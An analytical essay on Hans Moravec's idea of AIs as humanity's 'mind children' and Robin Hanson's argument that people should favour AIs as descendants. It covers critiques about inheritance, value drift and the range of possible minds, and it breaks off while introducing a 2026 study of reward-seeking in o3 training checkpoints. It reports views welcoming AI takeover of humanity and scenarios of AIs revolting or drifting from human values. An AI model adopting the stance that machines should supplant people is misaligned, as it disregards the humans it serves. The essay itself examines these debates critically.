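# Mind children: the idea that AIs are humanity's descendants

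## Moravec's idea of machines as children of the mind

"Mind children" is the roboticist Hans Moravec's name for intelligent machines, which he saw as the offspring of human minds and culture rather than human bodies. Moravec, who ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, used the phrase as the title of a book. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) predicted that machines would equal people within about forty years, then overtake and replace them, and he welcomed the prospect. The phrase is now used in a debate over whether AIs would be humanity's descendants, in the sense of coming from humans and inheriting traits from them. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, uses it to argue that people should favour AIs as their descendants.

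### The argument of the book

Moravec's case runs in four steps:

1. People inherit from earlier generations through genes and through culture, and culture now carries more.
2. Culture changes much faster than genes do.
3. Machines will become able to carry and extend culture without human bodies.
4. So the human line can continue in machines.

Moravec writes that genes defined our distant ancestors almost totally, while modern people also rely on a growing store of information in nervous systems, libraries and computers. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) puts the human stock of DNA at about a billion bits. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) judged that the cultural side, measured as information, is "already by far the larger part of us". In his account, culture also develops faster than genes, because learning does not need a new body for each new experience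 and language passes discoveries on to others. He says technical society rediscovers in years what took biological evolution millions of years.

Some evolutionary theorists have since taken up a similar position. Waring and Wood, an economist and an ecologist, describe a shift in human inheritance "from DNA to cultural signals", driven partly by culture's greater capacity for rapid adaptation. The blog post *An argument against the possibility of a memetic takeover* reports the opposing view that cultural evolution cannot break free of genetic evolution at all. Moravec can accept much of this for the present, since he says that culture "still depends utterly on biological human beings" and expects it to break free only when machines can look after themselves.

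Moravec based his date for that on the retina. It sends the brain about a million signals ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to compute each one, or a billion instructions per second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume. Moravec compromised on a factor of 10,000, which gave ten trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. A desk computer of the time had about a millionth of that power. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so desk computers would catch up in forty, or around 2028. His estimates varied. In an online preface to his next book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), Moravec recalls thinking in 1978 that a crash program might need only ten years, and he again sets the wait at forty years, but for a much cheaper machine.

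Moravec concludes that "the new genetic takeover will be complete" once machines can manage their own "maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". He expects culture to then pass from one generation of machines to the next, leaving human DNA "out of a job".

The last step relies on a value judgment as well as a forecast. A national library holds far more information than its readers' genes, and nobody calls it a descendant, so Moravec's conclusion also depends on his belief that the cultural half of a person is the half worth continuing. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, Brad Leithauser (1989) quotes Moravec's prologue, which describes people as "uncomfortable halfbreeds, part biology, part culture". Elsewhere in his book, Moravec complains that genes usually survive a death, in children and relatives, while much of what a mind has worked to acquire does not. Someone who thinks that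 bodies and families are also worth handing on could accept all of his predictions and still reject the conclusion.

### Built machines and uploaded people

The book describes two kinds of heir, robots that people design and build and uploaded people, whose minds Moravec thought could move from their brains into computers. Only an uploaded person has a particular human being as an ancestor. Later writers, including Hanson, call an uploaded person an em, short for emulation, which is a particular human brain scanned and run as software.

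Moravec proposed uploading as a way for people to keep up with intelligent machines. Long life would lose much of its point, he wrote, if people spent it "staring stupidly" at machines that had to explain their discoveries in baby-talk. Genetic engineering would not help much, because a superhuman made of protein would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". He instead imagined an operation in which a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans the top few millimetres of brain and writes a program that models them. The patient can press and release a button that switches the program in and overrides the living tissue, until satisfied that there is no difference. The surgeon then makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and repeats the process layer by layer until the skull is empty. The old body dies, and the patient wakes in a new one.

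The story is persuasive because the change is gradual, and the patient never notices a moment at which one person stops and another begins. But it depends on the assumption that a program that reproduces the tissue's signals also reproduces the patient's experience, which a doubter would dispute.

The uploaded person does not stay recognisable for long either. Moravec imagines patients thinking a thousand times faster, reducing their capacity for boredom, copying themselves and merging memories with other people, until "you will remember mostly other people's experiences". In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he calls the two kinds of heir "ex-humans" and "ex-companies". Ex-companies are automated firms that keep operating after their owners no longer control them. In his account, the two kinds trade designs in space until their different origins no longer show.

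### What happens to the parents

In the book's most quoted phrase, the human race is "usurped by its own artificial progeny". The phrase is less bleak and odder in context, because Moravec has just said that what awaits is "not oblivion" but a future best described as "postbiological" or even "supernatural". He then compares the machines to children, in a passage that Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese article about Moravec, gives in translation. He predicts that people will benefit from the machines' labour for a while, but that sooner or later the machines will leave to seek their fortunes, as natural children do, and the aged parents will quietly fade out.

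In later writings Moravec described in more detail how humans would fade away. In the 1991 essay, production moves into space and people stay on Earth in a subsidised nature preserve. By 1994 he had worked out a pension scheme in which taxes on robot industries support everyone and the retirement age gradually falls towards birth. Anyone who wants to outgrow human limits must give up the pension, the vote and residence on Earth. The scheme does not last, however, because beings in space develop faster than Earth does. Those that fall behind are likely to be "eaten", which Moravec thinks may be a routine fate for people who wait too long to leave.

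He was blunter in *Superhumanism*, a *Wired* profile by Charles Platt: "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions" (Platt, 1995). He expects the takeover to be "swift and painless", and he denies that it amounts to extinction, any more than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before it. The comparison is weak because parents die of age whether or not they have children, while in Moravec's scenario the machines' expansion is what ends humanity.

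He also holds that little need be lost. In the 1991 essay, humanity's biological heritage is "safely stored in libraries at least". He suggests to Platt that the machines could recreate human civilisation in simulation, using very few resources, out of the same interest that people have in the origins of life. That is a weak guarantee, because people's interest in the origins of life does not lead them to do much for bacteria.

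### Whether the heirs share human values

The loss of humanity would be easier to accept if its machine heirs wanted what people want. In 1991 Moravec described intelligent machines as "learning our skills, sharing our goals, and being shaped by our values". In *Robot* (Moravec, 1999), the sequel to *Mind Children*, the machines "share our goals and values". The later wording claims more, because a child who rebels against a strict home is shaped by its parents' values without sharing them.

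The sentence in *Robot* gives no reason to believe its description of the machines, but Moravec offers reasons elsewhere. He told Platt that robots will learn everything they know from people, and that "their goals and their methods will be imitations of ours". In the 1994 essay, he also proposes building the law into the software of robot companies, in an elaborate version of the three laws that the novelist Isaac Asimov invented for fictional robots. Companies built this way would have "no desire to cheat", though the laws would need a period of tuning. People now call this aim alignment, meaning that an AI's aims and behaviour are ones that its makers, or people generally, intend or would accept.

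Both reasons concern machines that people still teach and program. In the long run, however, Moravec predicts that the built-in laws will "diminish in significance" as the machines rewrite themselves far from human voters and taxes. Their basic principles will change now and then, through accident or study, and selection will decide which versions spread. This is close to what later writers call value drift, a change over time in what a population or a line of minds wants and approves of that is not mainly caused by good reasons. Moravec's one safeguard is reputation, because long-lived beings with vast memories would prefer to deal with the trustworthy. That gives the machines a reason to treat each other honestly, but much less reason to be kind to people who have nothing to trade.

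So Moravec argues for shared values at the start, but mostly assumes them for the period when the machines replace people. He has since given up part of the argument. In the interview that Huxiu describes, Moravec, now 77, says he had expected advanced AI to consist of modular programs that people would write for each function. Neural networks instead develop their abilities from data, and he concludes that people have even less chance of constraining them. He still regards replacement as a natural succession and not an evil, though he allows that it could end in an Oedipal conflict. The argument from imitation still holds, and may be stronger for systems that learn from human writing.

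### Three meanings of "child"

Calling a machine a child can mean that people made it, that it inherits their traits, or that they owe it a parent's goodwill. That goodwill includes care, pride in its success, and perhaps a readiness to make way for it.

Being made by people is a historical fact about any AI, as it is about any bridge. Inheritance comes in degrees and has to be checked trait by trait, because a machine might take over human skills and facts without human affections. Whether people owe an AI goodwill is a moral question. None of the three guarantees the others. Adoptive parents owe their child everything that parents owe, though they did not make the child. Nobody owes anything to a computer virus, though its author made it and it may embody many of the author's tricks.

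Moravec's family language mixes claims about origin, inheritance and moral attitude. In *Robot*, the machines "grow from us", which is a claim about origin, and "share our goals and values", which is a claim about inheritance. The published description of *Robot* then infers a moral attitude from the metaphor: "since they are our children, we will want them to outdistance us".

### Early reactions and the revival of 2026

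Leithauser, reviewing *Mind Children* for *The New Yorker* in January 1989, found it "thought-provoking on every page" but had two serious complaints. The first was that Moravec calls a robot's success and danger signals "pleasure" and "pain", then drops the quotation marks and uses the words as if they meant what they mean for people, skipping the question of whether anything human is permanently closed to machines. Leithauser also suspected that mortality shapes human life so deeply that an immortal person would not be human. It may be, he wrote, that "on the day when man makes himself immortal he makes himself extinct". This second complaint is about inheritance, and it applies to uploaded people as much as to robots.

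Others were appalled. Platt reports that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, complained that the book was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose twice called Moravec's ideas "horrific". Platt gives no reasoning behind Weizenbaum's comparison, so it shows how strongly he objected but doesn't refute Moravec's premises.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky sided with Moravec. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, an essay for *Scientific American*, Minsky (1994) saw little sense in thinking in terms of "us" and "them" and preferred to speak of mind-children. He answered the title's question with "Yes, but they will be our children". He expected people to replace their own bodies and brains part by part, though, so his heirs are largely transformed human beings. He also asked what mind-children should know and who should decide their attributes, and so treated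 their character as something for people to settle in advance.

People who build AI were discussing the idea again in 2026. Laura Spinney's *Guardian* article *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (May 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told guests, all of them AI workers, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about biological procreation, and that they could upload their minds instead. This is one guest's paraphrase of one host, so it doesn't show how many in the industry agree. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, September 2026) traces similar predictions by technology executives back to Moravec.

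Journalists have begun to call people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir "AI successionists". In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the critic Émile Torres (2026) argues that the label hides a division, because many in Silicon Valley reject the idea of AI as the rightful heir and want the successors to be transformed versions of themselves. The host at Spinney's dinner was talking about uploading, which a person can look forward to without wanting to hand the world to machines that were never people.

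## Whether AIs are our descendants, and whether that is a reason to favour them

Moravec more or less assumed that people would feel like parents towards their machine heirs. Hanson, who was an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 before he turned to economics, argues that they should. He makes his fullest case in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, an essay published in the online magazine Quillette in August 2023, soon after a petition demanded a six-month halt to some AI research.

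### The argument from descent

Hanson reasons in seven steps:

1. A person's "genes" are whatever parts of the person code for their own behaviour and that of their descendants.
2. For at least the last ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture and not in DNA.
3. People are giving these cultural genes to AIs, because they want AIs that can deal with them and share their world.
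4. AIs that help to build better AIs will tend to pass the same traits on.
5. So AIs will carry people's genes, and are their descendants.
6. Natural selection favours instincts to favour one's descendants, even very different ones, and does not favour siding with one's own generation against later ones.
7. So an instinct to fight AIs because they are strange is "a huge evolutionary mistake".

The traits he means include awe, laughter, love, markets, law and democracy. He insists that AIs are "literally our descendants", not a rival species living alongside people. He objects to the demand that people build only AIs that are fully aligned, which he takes to mean "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". That is unfair to many people who use the word, since an AI that wanted decent things of its own accord would also count as aligned.

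Hanson illustrates the mistake by imagining someone who wants to ban space travel. This person argues that people on Earth dominate now, but space is much bigger, so if anyone leaves, space people will eventually dominate and might even kill everyone on Earth. It would therefore be safer to let nobody leave. Hanson replies that no space people exist yet. Everyone's genes are on Earth and settlers would carry copies of them, so keeping people at home gives nobody's genes a general advantage.

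For example, suppose families A and B each have 1,000 members on Earth, and space has room for another 10,000 people. If both families are equally good at settling space, each adds 5,000 members and remains half of the total. If A supplies only 2,000 of the settlers, it grows to 3,000 members while B grows to 9,000. A has then tripled in number, but its share has fallen from a half to a quarter.

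Hanson allows for families like A. In his blog post *Fertile Factions*, he says opposing settlement makes evolutionary sense for people who expect their descendants to be worse than average at leaving Earth. If the growth of the whole population also counts as a benefit, their descendants' disadvantage would have to be much larger for opposition to make sense. He reasons the same way about AI. In his view, human minds are one kind among a vast range of possible minds, and AIs are the descendants who will spread through the rest of that range.

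### Which loyalties spread a person's genes

*Fertile Factions* places the space comparison within a wider theory of partiality, or favouring one's own side. Hanson calls a faction "fertile" if its members tend to carry more of your genes or memes than the rest of the population. A meme is a piece of culture that spreads by copying, such as a tune or a custom. Nations, religions and even fandoms are fertile, so selection can favour loyalty to them.

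Other loyalties do not help spread your genes in this way. Siding with your own generation against all later ones does not normally help, because later generations carry your genes too. Siding with your own sex does not help either, because reproduction keeps the two sexes in balance. If introverts do well only while they are fairly rare, promoting them makes them more common, and they do worse until their numbers fall back.

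Hanson's examples of infertile factions are people who would ban space travel, people who oppose AI, and people who might object to "mirror" humans, who would be made from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules and so be immune to ordinary diseases. He suspects that evolution gave people many specific loyalties that did help them reproduce, and that they then generalised these into a liking for whatever resembles them. He compares this to the way a taste for fertile sex has come to include infertile kinds.

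One commenter under the post objected that selfish generations can do well. If a policy enriches one family for a few decades and ruins the world a century later, that family's descendants may make up a larger share of the survivors. So favouring one's own generation is infertile only when the harm to later people falls roughly evenly on everyone's descendants.

Hanson's argument also has a timing problem when applied to AI. Until human-level AIs exist, there is no rival group of AIs for humans to side against. Once they do exist, other humans will carry more of any given person's DNA than the AIs do, and perhaps more of that person's culture. Humanity would then be a fertile faction by Hanson's own definition. He partly concedes this in the Quillette essay, where he says that promoting one's own side might make sense once Earth people and space people coexist. The argument is therefore better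 as a reason to let AIs come into existence than as a guide to whose side to take afterwards.

### The exchange in *Singularity Hypotheses*

Hanson was already calling AIs descendants in 2012, though without the evolutionary theory. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued in *Intelligence explosion* (2012) that people may well create human-level AI before 2100, that vastly more capable AI would probably follow, and that the result could destroy everything people value if nobody controlled it. In a short reply in the same book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, Hanson said they had described a faster version of an ordinary conflict between generations.

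In his account, human capacities have grown at an accelerating rate over the very long run, and values have changed faster when capacities did. Lifespans have not shortened, so people now see more change in their lifetimes than their ancestors did, and they live alongside younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike.

Hanson quotes a passage from Muehlhauser and Salamon about the danger from AI, but replaces its references to AI and machines with "descendants". The result is a warning about descendants who outdo their elders at everything, have no reason to bargain with them, and may destroy what their elders value unless specifically programmed to preserve it. He concludes that it hardly matters whether the descendants are "machines or biological meat".

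He uses the term "value totalitarians" for people who would slow progress until they could guarantee AIs' values. Their plan would require either that every team building AI agree on good values or that the first successful team stop all the others. He is wary of the power this would take, but he concedes that the plan deserves consideration.

The substitution is clever, but it shows something only if the altered passage is still true. Parents do not program their children, yet most children leave intact much of what their parents value. A similar objection appears in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that reprints the reply. The poster points out that people could also call a nuclear weapon design or a computer virus their child, but this would be no reason to treat it like one. Hanson would have to show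 that AIs are "like descendants on the dimensions that matter".

The objection is stronger against Hanson's 2012 version of the argument than against his 2023 one. In 2012 he put little weight on what AIs would inherit, and emphasised that they would come later and be more capable. By 2023 he was relying on inheritance, and a bomb doesn't inherit anyone's laughter or love of liberty. A virus does inherit something from its author, but Hanson could reasonably call it a very poor sort of descendant. To rely on inheritance, though, he has to show that AIs inherit a great deal, which depends on the particular machines and on how far training passes on human values.

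### What AIs inherit, and from whom

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on the blog On Memetics, criticises Hanson's definition of "genes" for lumping culture together with DNA, so that nobody can tell which line of inheritance "descendant" refers to. People carry several lines, each with its own generations. Machines will probably inherit from human culture, but not from human DNA unless people make a considerable effort to preserve it. On this view, an objection to being replaced by machines is "one lineage complaining about competition with another lineage" and involves no evolutionary mistake.

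The two lineages may already be in conflict. The same blogger blames culture for falling birth rates, arguing that people spend time and money on learning and passing on ideas instead of on children. The post also claims that Hanson's definition would make excreted gut bacteria our descendants, but this example is weaker because gut bacteria have little to do with coding for human behaviour.

Hanson heard a short version of this objection in 2023, in a series of recorded conversations about AI. According to the game designer Frank Lantz's paraphrase in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Hanson that AIs will never have our genes, and Hanson answered that they could have our memes, some of our design features, and our choices between such things as democracy and autocracy. Hanson may well be right, but his answer leaves open how much of one kind of inheritance makes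 up for losing the other if someone cares about both, since few parents would trade a child for a successful book.

Hanson also gives no count to support his claim that most human genes are now cultural. Henrich, in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, argues that the interaction between genes and culture has driven human evolution for over a million years. If so, it may not be possible to say how much of what makes us human comes from each. The traits Hanson himself lists are hard to divide this way. People learn about markets and democracy, but babies laugh before they have learned much culture, and love also depends on a nervous system that DNA helps to build. An AI trained on human writing receives an enormous amount of material about laughter, but that doesn't show that it inherits laughter.

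Even if AIs are some people's descendants, they may not be everyone's. A parent passes half of their DNA to each child, but it is much less clear what a bus driver with no published writing passes to an AI, beyond a language and some customs that the AI would have learned from other people anyway. A few companies choose the training material and decide what character the AI should have. Hanson says in *Fertile Factions* that opposing AI can make evolutionary sense for people who expect to be less able than others to pass their memes or mental features to artificial minds. He presents these people as an exception, but they could be most of the world's population.

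Hanson could answer that shared culture counts no matter who wrote it down, just as a niece counts towards her aunt's genetic success. This is fair for traits that nearly everyone has, such as humour or the habit of trading. It is less comforting to speakers of a language with few written records or members of a small religion, because an AI could carry much of human culture but almost none of theirs.

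### What natural selection favours

Even if AIs are everyone's descendants, Hanson's conclusion is only about selection. When he writes that natural selection "does not approve" of favouring one's own generation, this is shorthand for saying that such a habit tends not to spread. Someone who cares more about humans surviving than about human culture spreading as widely as possible has not made a factual mistake. Hanson's comparison with sex works against him, because people who learn why evolution gave them a taste for sex do not usually conclude that they should give up the kinds that cannot lead to children.

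He seems aware of the gap. Towards the end of *Fertile Factions* he asks, "do you really want to promote infertile factions?", which leaves readers free to say yes. In Lantz's paraphrase, he also tries to narrow the gap by arguing that people often find it hard to know what they want, so a theory's prediction that they would want something may give them some reason to endorse it.

This is sensible advice about a weak or confused preference. But most people are not confused about wanting humanity to continue, and it would take a very good theory to change their minds. Lantz also reports Hanson's prediction that creatures loyal to their lineage will win out over those loyal to their present form. Hanson may be right, but that would not oblige people to want this outcome.

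### Ems as a test case

Ems are useful for testing the word "descendant" because they run on artificial hardware, like any other AI, but inherit far more. An em would start with one person's memories, attachments and sense of humour. It would not inherit that person's DNA, but it would inherit much of the DNA's effect on behaviour, because the DNA helped shape how the brain works. By Hanson's definition of genes, an em inherits nearly everything a particular person has, which is more than that person's children inherit. A trained AI inherits only what its training material and its makers' methods convey.

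So "descendant" is a matter of degree, and if emulation works, the word fits one of the two kinds of machine much better than the other. The economist Bryan Caplan complained on Econlib that Hanson's book *The Age of Em* quietly assumes that ems are "just as human as you or me". His evidence was that the book says so little about the lives of biological humans. Hanson took this as a complaint about language and emphasis.

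Hanson distinguishes between kinds of AI. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, April 2023), he suggests that ems may long remain more cost-effective than other AIs at many important tasks. He thinks this should calm many fears about AI, at least for people who, like him, see ems as "far more 'human'" than other kinds.

If it is reassuring that ems are more human, as that remark concedes, then it is reasonable to be less reassured by machines that are less human, even if both are called descendants. A commenter on the LessWrong post makes a related point about the 2012 exchange. Hanson had written that Muehlhauser and Salamon seemed wary even of emulated brains, but the commenter thinks they meant AIs loosely inspired by the brain. The commenter adds that ems have no "value loading problem", since nobody has to work out how to put human values into a copy of a human brain.

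### The charge of "othering"

In the April essay, Hanson also accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, by which he means marking out a group for suspicion, exclusion, hostility or domination. He blames this partly on prejudice against "the very idea of a metal mind" and partly on a fear of change, which grows when people know little about what is coming. People who other a group close ranks against it and refuse to trade or negotiate with it in the usual way, but Hanson thinks the last few centuries show that people usually do better by trading with their enemies than by trying to control or destroy them. He warns that people's fear of AI could lead to the conflict they want to avoid, if they refuse to free AIs that resent their position and the AIs revolt.

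He also doubts that AIs would form one side and humans the other. In *Fertile Factions* he expects artificial minds to be able to join human nations, religions and fandoms. According to Lantz, he predicts that AIs will continue the argument between Plato and Aristotle, and will care about *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. This is a good point, though a limited one. A shared trait, such as running on chips or being tall, does not by itself give two AIs or two people a common cause.

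Critics reply that some differences are good grounds for fear. Racial prejudice treats a harmless difference as a threat and overlooks the much more important things people share. But if an AI differs from people in what it is willing to do to them, someone who fears it is responding to a difference that matters. In Lantz's account, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tells Hanson that the followers of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI research shut down worldwide, are worried about a takeover by something trivial, which people would not value at all, rather than by something different. Aaronson finds it hard to imagine a machine that could plan a takeover and still be uninteresting.

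Mowshowitz openly defends partiality towards humans. In the conversation that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson says that people demand far more conformity from AIs than from their own grandchildren. Mowshowitz replies that he does demand it, and that he would be confused and upset if his grandchildren differed from him in the way he expects AIs to. Hanson then suggests that this partiality might be justified because being human could be a proxy for other things that people care about, and Mowshowitz agrees.

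This is a better defence than bare loyalty to the species, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A proxy is useful while the real thing is hard to check, and nobody can yet reliably tell what an AI cares about. The proxy should count for less when people have good evidence about a machine's character. It also misclassifies ems, which would fail a test of biology despite having most of what the test was meant to detect. So Mowshowitz has a good reason to be cautious about unfamiliar AIs, but not to be permanently hostile to AIs.

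Caution of this kind need not wrong anyone. The LessWrong poster points out that people have to decide what sort of AI to build. If choosing a friendly design over an unfriendly one counts as brainwashing, or as cruelly preventing the unfriendly AI from existing, then the opposite choice wrongs the friendly AI in the same way. Hanson's comparison with space settlers depends on the settlers not existing yet, so that nobody has a rival to oppose. For the same reason, nobody exists to complain when people are choosy about which minds they create.

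## Whether AI values would differ more than those of future humans

Hanson's second argument, the argument from value drift, is that human values will change so much even without AI that AIs with different values pose no special problem. There is less reason to be choosy about AI minds if humans left to themselves would end up with equally strange values.

### The argument and its arithmetic

Hanson put the argument briefly in 2023, when many people were calling for a pause in AI development. It has three premises and a conclusion:

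1. Humans are culturally plastic, which means that upbringing and culture can greatly alter what they value.
2. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed a great deal, at rates that roughly track technology and the economy.
3. Technology and the economy will probably change more than fifty times faster within the next century or so.
4. So our descendants will soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour. They will be "unaligned" with us even if nobody builds AI.

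He adds that if this happens soon enough, it will bring the kind of conflict between overlapping generations that he described in 2012. Most people who responded said they still worried far more about unaligned AIs than unaligned humans, because the humans would share much more of their values. He complained that they could not explain why.

Past growth gives some support to a figure like fifty. In the conversations that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson says that 20,000 years ago the economy doubled every 250,000 years, a few centuries ago it doubled every thousand years, and now it doubles every fifteen. So growth sped up about 250-fold and then about 67-fold, though two jumps are not much evidence for a third. A further fiftyfold jump would cut the doubling time to 3.6 months. This fits Hanson's forecast, quoted in the critical post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, that the economy will double "every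 few months or faster" after a transition, though there he allows a few centuries for the transition to begin.

If change came fifty times faster than it does today, the 30 years between parents and children would bring as much change as 1,500 years at today's pace. That is far more than has happened since the year 500, because the pace was much slower for most of that time. With the economy doubling every fifteen years, 1,500 years would bring 100 doublings, compared with only ten in ten thousand years of farming, when each doubling took a thousand years. But 100 doublings would multiply the economy by about 10<sup>30</sup>, and it is hard to believe that such growth could last a whole generation, so the 1,500 years are better taken as an illustration of the rate than as a forecast.

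The calculation also assumes that values change in proportion to the economy. Hanson claims only a rough link in his second premise, and some of his other remarks weaken it. He told Mowshowitz that a given rate of economic change disrupted society more a century ago, when people were moving from the country to cities, than it does now, when most of the change happens out of sight. He also thinks people gave up "forager values" for "farmer values" and have partly returned to forager values as they grew richer. If values can reverse direction, faster change need not take them proportionally further from where they started. If they wandered at random, fifty times as many steps would take them only about seven times as far, since distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps.

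The words "even without AI" present a further difficulty. Children take about twenty years to raise, so it is hard to see how an economy that depends on human workers could double every few months. Growth that fast probably needs workers that people can make quickly, such as ems or other AIs. Without them, Hanson can still argue that human values will drift a long way, but the drift might take many centuries.

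### Whether the case against AI proves too much

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, used the argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the day they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By his paraphrase, their book argues that the training or natural selection that produced a mind reveals little about what it will want in new conditions. Someone who knew only how humans evolved, for example, could hardly have foreseen their taste for ice cream or for sex with contraception. Likewise, nobody can predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful enough to kill us, and most of the things they could want would lead them to do it. He also takes the book to say that minds capable of joy are rare, so AIs would probably have nothing valuable about them.

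Hanson objects that these arguments "prove way too much", because they apply to any descendants who change through selection or training. If we divide future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them", we can't predict what they will want, and they will be much more powerful than us. The same reasoning would then imply that they will kill us and that we must stop them from existing.

This is a good objection to the general claim that changed minds are dangerous, but a weaker one to a claim about how much of the old mind survives the change. A child who grows up in a very different culture still has a human brain, with human hunger, fear and attachment, whereas an AI's makers have to train anything comparable into it. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares see culture as minor relative to DNA, and this may well be where he and they disagree.

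In a comment on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, one of the book's authors replied that valuable things last when minds that care about them deliberately make more minds that care. The author added that random changes to a car engine's blueprint will ruin the engine, but "intelligent and well-intentioned and knowledgeable changes might not make it fail". Hanson answered that the book doesn't discuss such informed changes, and asked whether they were supposed to be more feasible for human descendants than for AIs.

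On Hanson's account, informed changes don't explain much of human history. He told Mowshowitz that argument is a weak force in changing values, and that people mostly go along with the world as it changes. So human culture has gone through many uninformed changes to its basic design and still works. Perhaps selection weeds out cultures that don't work, in which case markets might do the same for AIs. Or perhaps culture still works because every generation starts with much the same brain, which AIs don't have. The first explanation is also less reassuring than it seems, since selection keeps whatever spreads, whether or not it is kind.

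Hanson doubts that an AI's training tells us nothing about what it will want later. One commenter called this an unfair reading, since Yudkowsky's point is that people can't reliably predict the details. Hanson replied that if people could predict the broad features, they could make AIs with broad values they liked. Under a repost of Hanson's review, Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was predictable, because evolution gave animals rough detectors for useful things such as sugar, and one would expect new products to trigger them. Erich Grunewald answered that this argument works for sweets but not for poetry, chess or monasticism. If Grunewald is right, designers may know that something will go wrong but not what it will be.

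### Biology and the range of possible minds

The main objection to the argument from value drift is that human biology limits, or at least strongly biases, what people can come to value, and AIs need not share those biases. The AI researcher Katja Grace raised a version of this objection with Hanson in the first conversation Lantz describes. She suggested that AIs could have any values but humans couldn't, possibly because humans are a particular kind of biological creature.

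A commenter under *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* expressed the same worry with a stock joke, "You have no idea how BIG mindspace is," where mindspace is the range of all possible minds. The commenter says, half in jest, that generations of humans have disagreed about relatively trivial things, such as which god to believe in and which enemies it is acceptable to kill, and that wanting to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing material would be unlike any of those disagreements.

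Hanson first replies that culture already makes humans very pliable. His blog post *How Plastic Are Values?* quotes Henrich on chilli peppers, which evolved a chemical that sets off a pain channel in mammals. About a quarter of the world's adults now eat them routinely, so culture can teach people to enjoy something that causes pain. But culture has changed only what chilli-eaters enjoy. They still have the pain channel, still dislike burning their hands, and still enjoy things.

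Grace drew a similar distinction. She thought surface preferences change a lot but a core of values, such as wanting to experience happiness, has stayed much the same. Hanson answered that people in ancient times cared much less about happiness than we do. He also saw no principle for deciding which values are the core. You might not mind losing a song as long as people still like hip hop, or losing hip hop as long as they still like music, or losing music as long as they enjoy something similarly complex and difficult.

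The size of any change in values depends on how abstractly you describe it, which matters for the comparison with AI. Teenagers already differ greatly from their parents in the songs they like, while even ancient Egyptians were much like us in enjoying company and food. The changes that Hanson listed for Mowshowitz are somewhere in between. For example, people have stopped worshipping their ancestors' gods, show less respect to elders and family lines, and care more about romance relative to family duty. These are big changes, and many ancient people would have hated them. But they are changes in how people with families and friends arrange their lives, and the fear about AI is that it might not care about family or friends at all.

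Mowshowitz would be mostly fine, though not delighted, if a civilisation with the values of China in 2000 BC filled the galaxy, and he thinks the same is true of most past civilisations. He attributed this to the way physical, biological humans work. One man's preferences are limited evidence, but this test is useful because it compares actual human cultures, which have varied a great deal, with a machine whose values nobody has seen.

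Shared biology does not prevent humans from having values that are terrible for others, since people with ordinary human brains have exterminated other peoples. But it does seem to rule out a whole population with no interest in anything that other humans care about.

Hanson accepts that AIs other than ems could in principle have any values. His second reply is that in practice, at least in the shorter run, they will take on social roles once filled by humans or similar to human ones, and their makers will shape them to fit. He told Grace that a machine that cares only about making paperclips is a "cartoonish extreme" because no plausible selection process would produce it.

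He is right that the size of mindspace proves little on its own. Almost every possible string of letters is gibberish, yet most printed books make sense, because nobody chooses their letters at random. The answer depends on which kinds of minds the methods people actually use will produce.

### Upbringing and training

Hanson thinks those methods are much like bringing up a child. We put children in situations that press them to act as if they had our values, and eventually they acquire them. AI companies press their products to act the same way, because such products sell better, so he sees no reason to expect a different result. Grace doubted his prediction that AIs will care about *Star Trek*, arguing that ChatGPT can only pretend to care, and only briefly.

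Comparing AI training to raising children leaves out children's innate dispositions. Their brains already incline them to copy, seek approval and form attachments. A cat raised alongside them learns some of the household's rules but does not adopt the family's politics. A critic in *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* says that current AIs and their training are far from what produces a well-behaved human.

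In an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that language models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, and so learn early what people mean by honesty or helpfulness. Evolution, by contrast, could not give humans a desire to spread their genes, because humans had no concept of genetic fitness until recently. Carlsmith thinks this difference makes human concepts more likely to shape what AIs want, though he allows that an AI can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

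The same caveat applies to Hanson's point about social roles. An embezzler can be an excellent accountant for years, so a firm can't infer much about what its accountant wants from being satisfied with the accounts. An AI that fits smoothly into the economy has shown that it can do what people reward. Finding out whether it shares their values requires seeing what it does when those values conflict with the reward.

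### Evidence from current models

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, did roughly this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They used four saved stages of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that was meant to improve capability and included no safety training.

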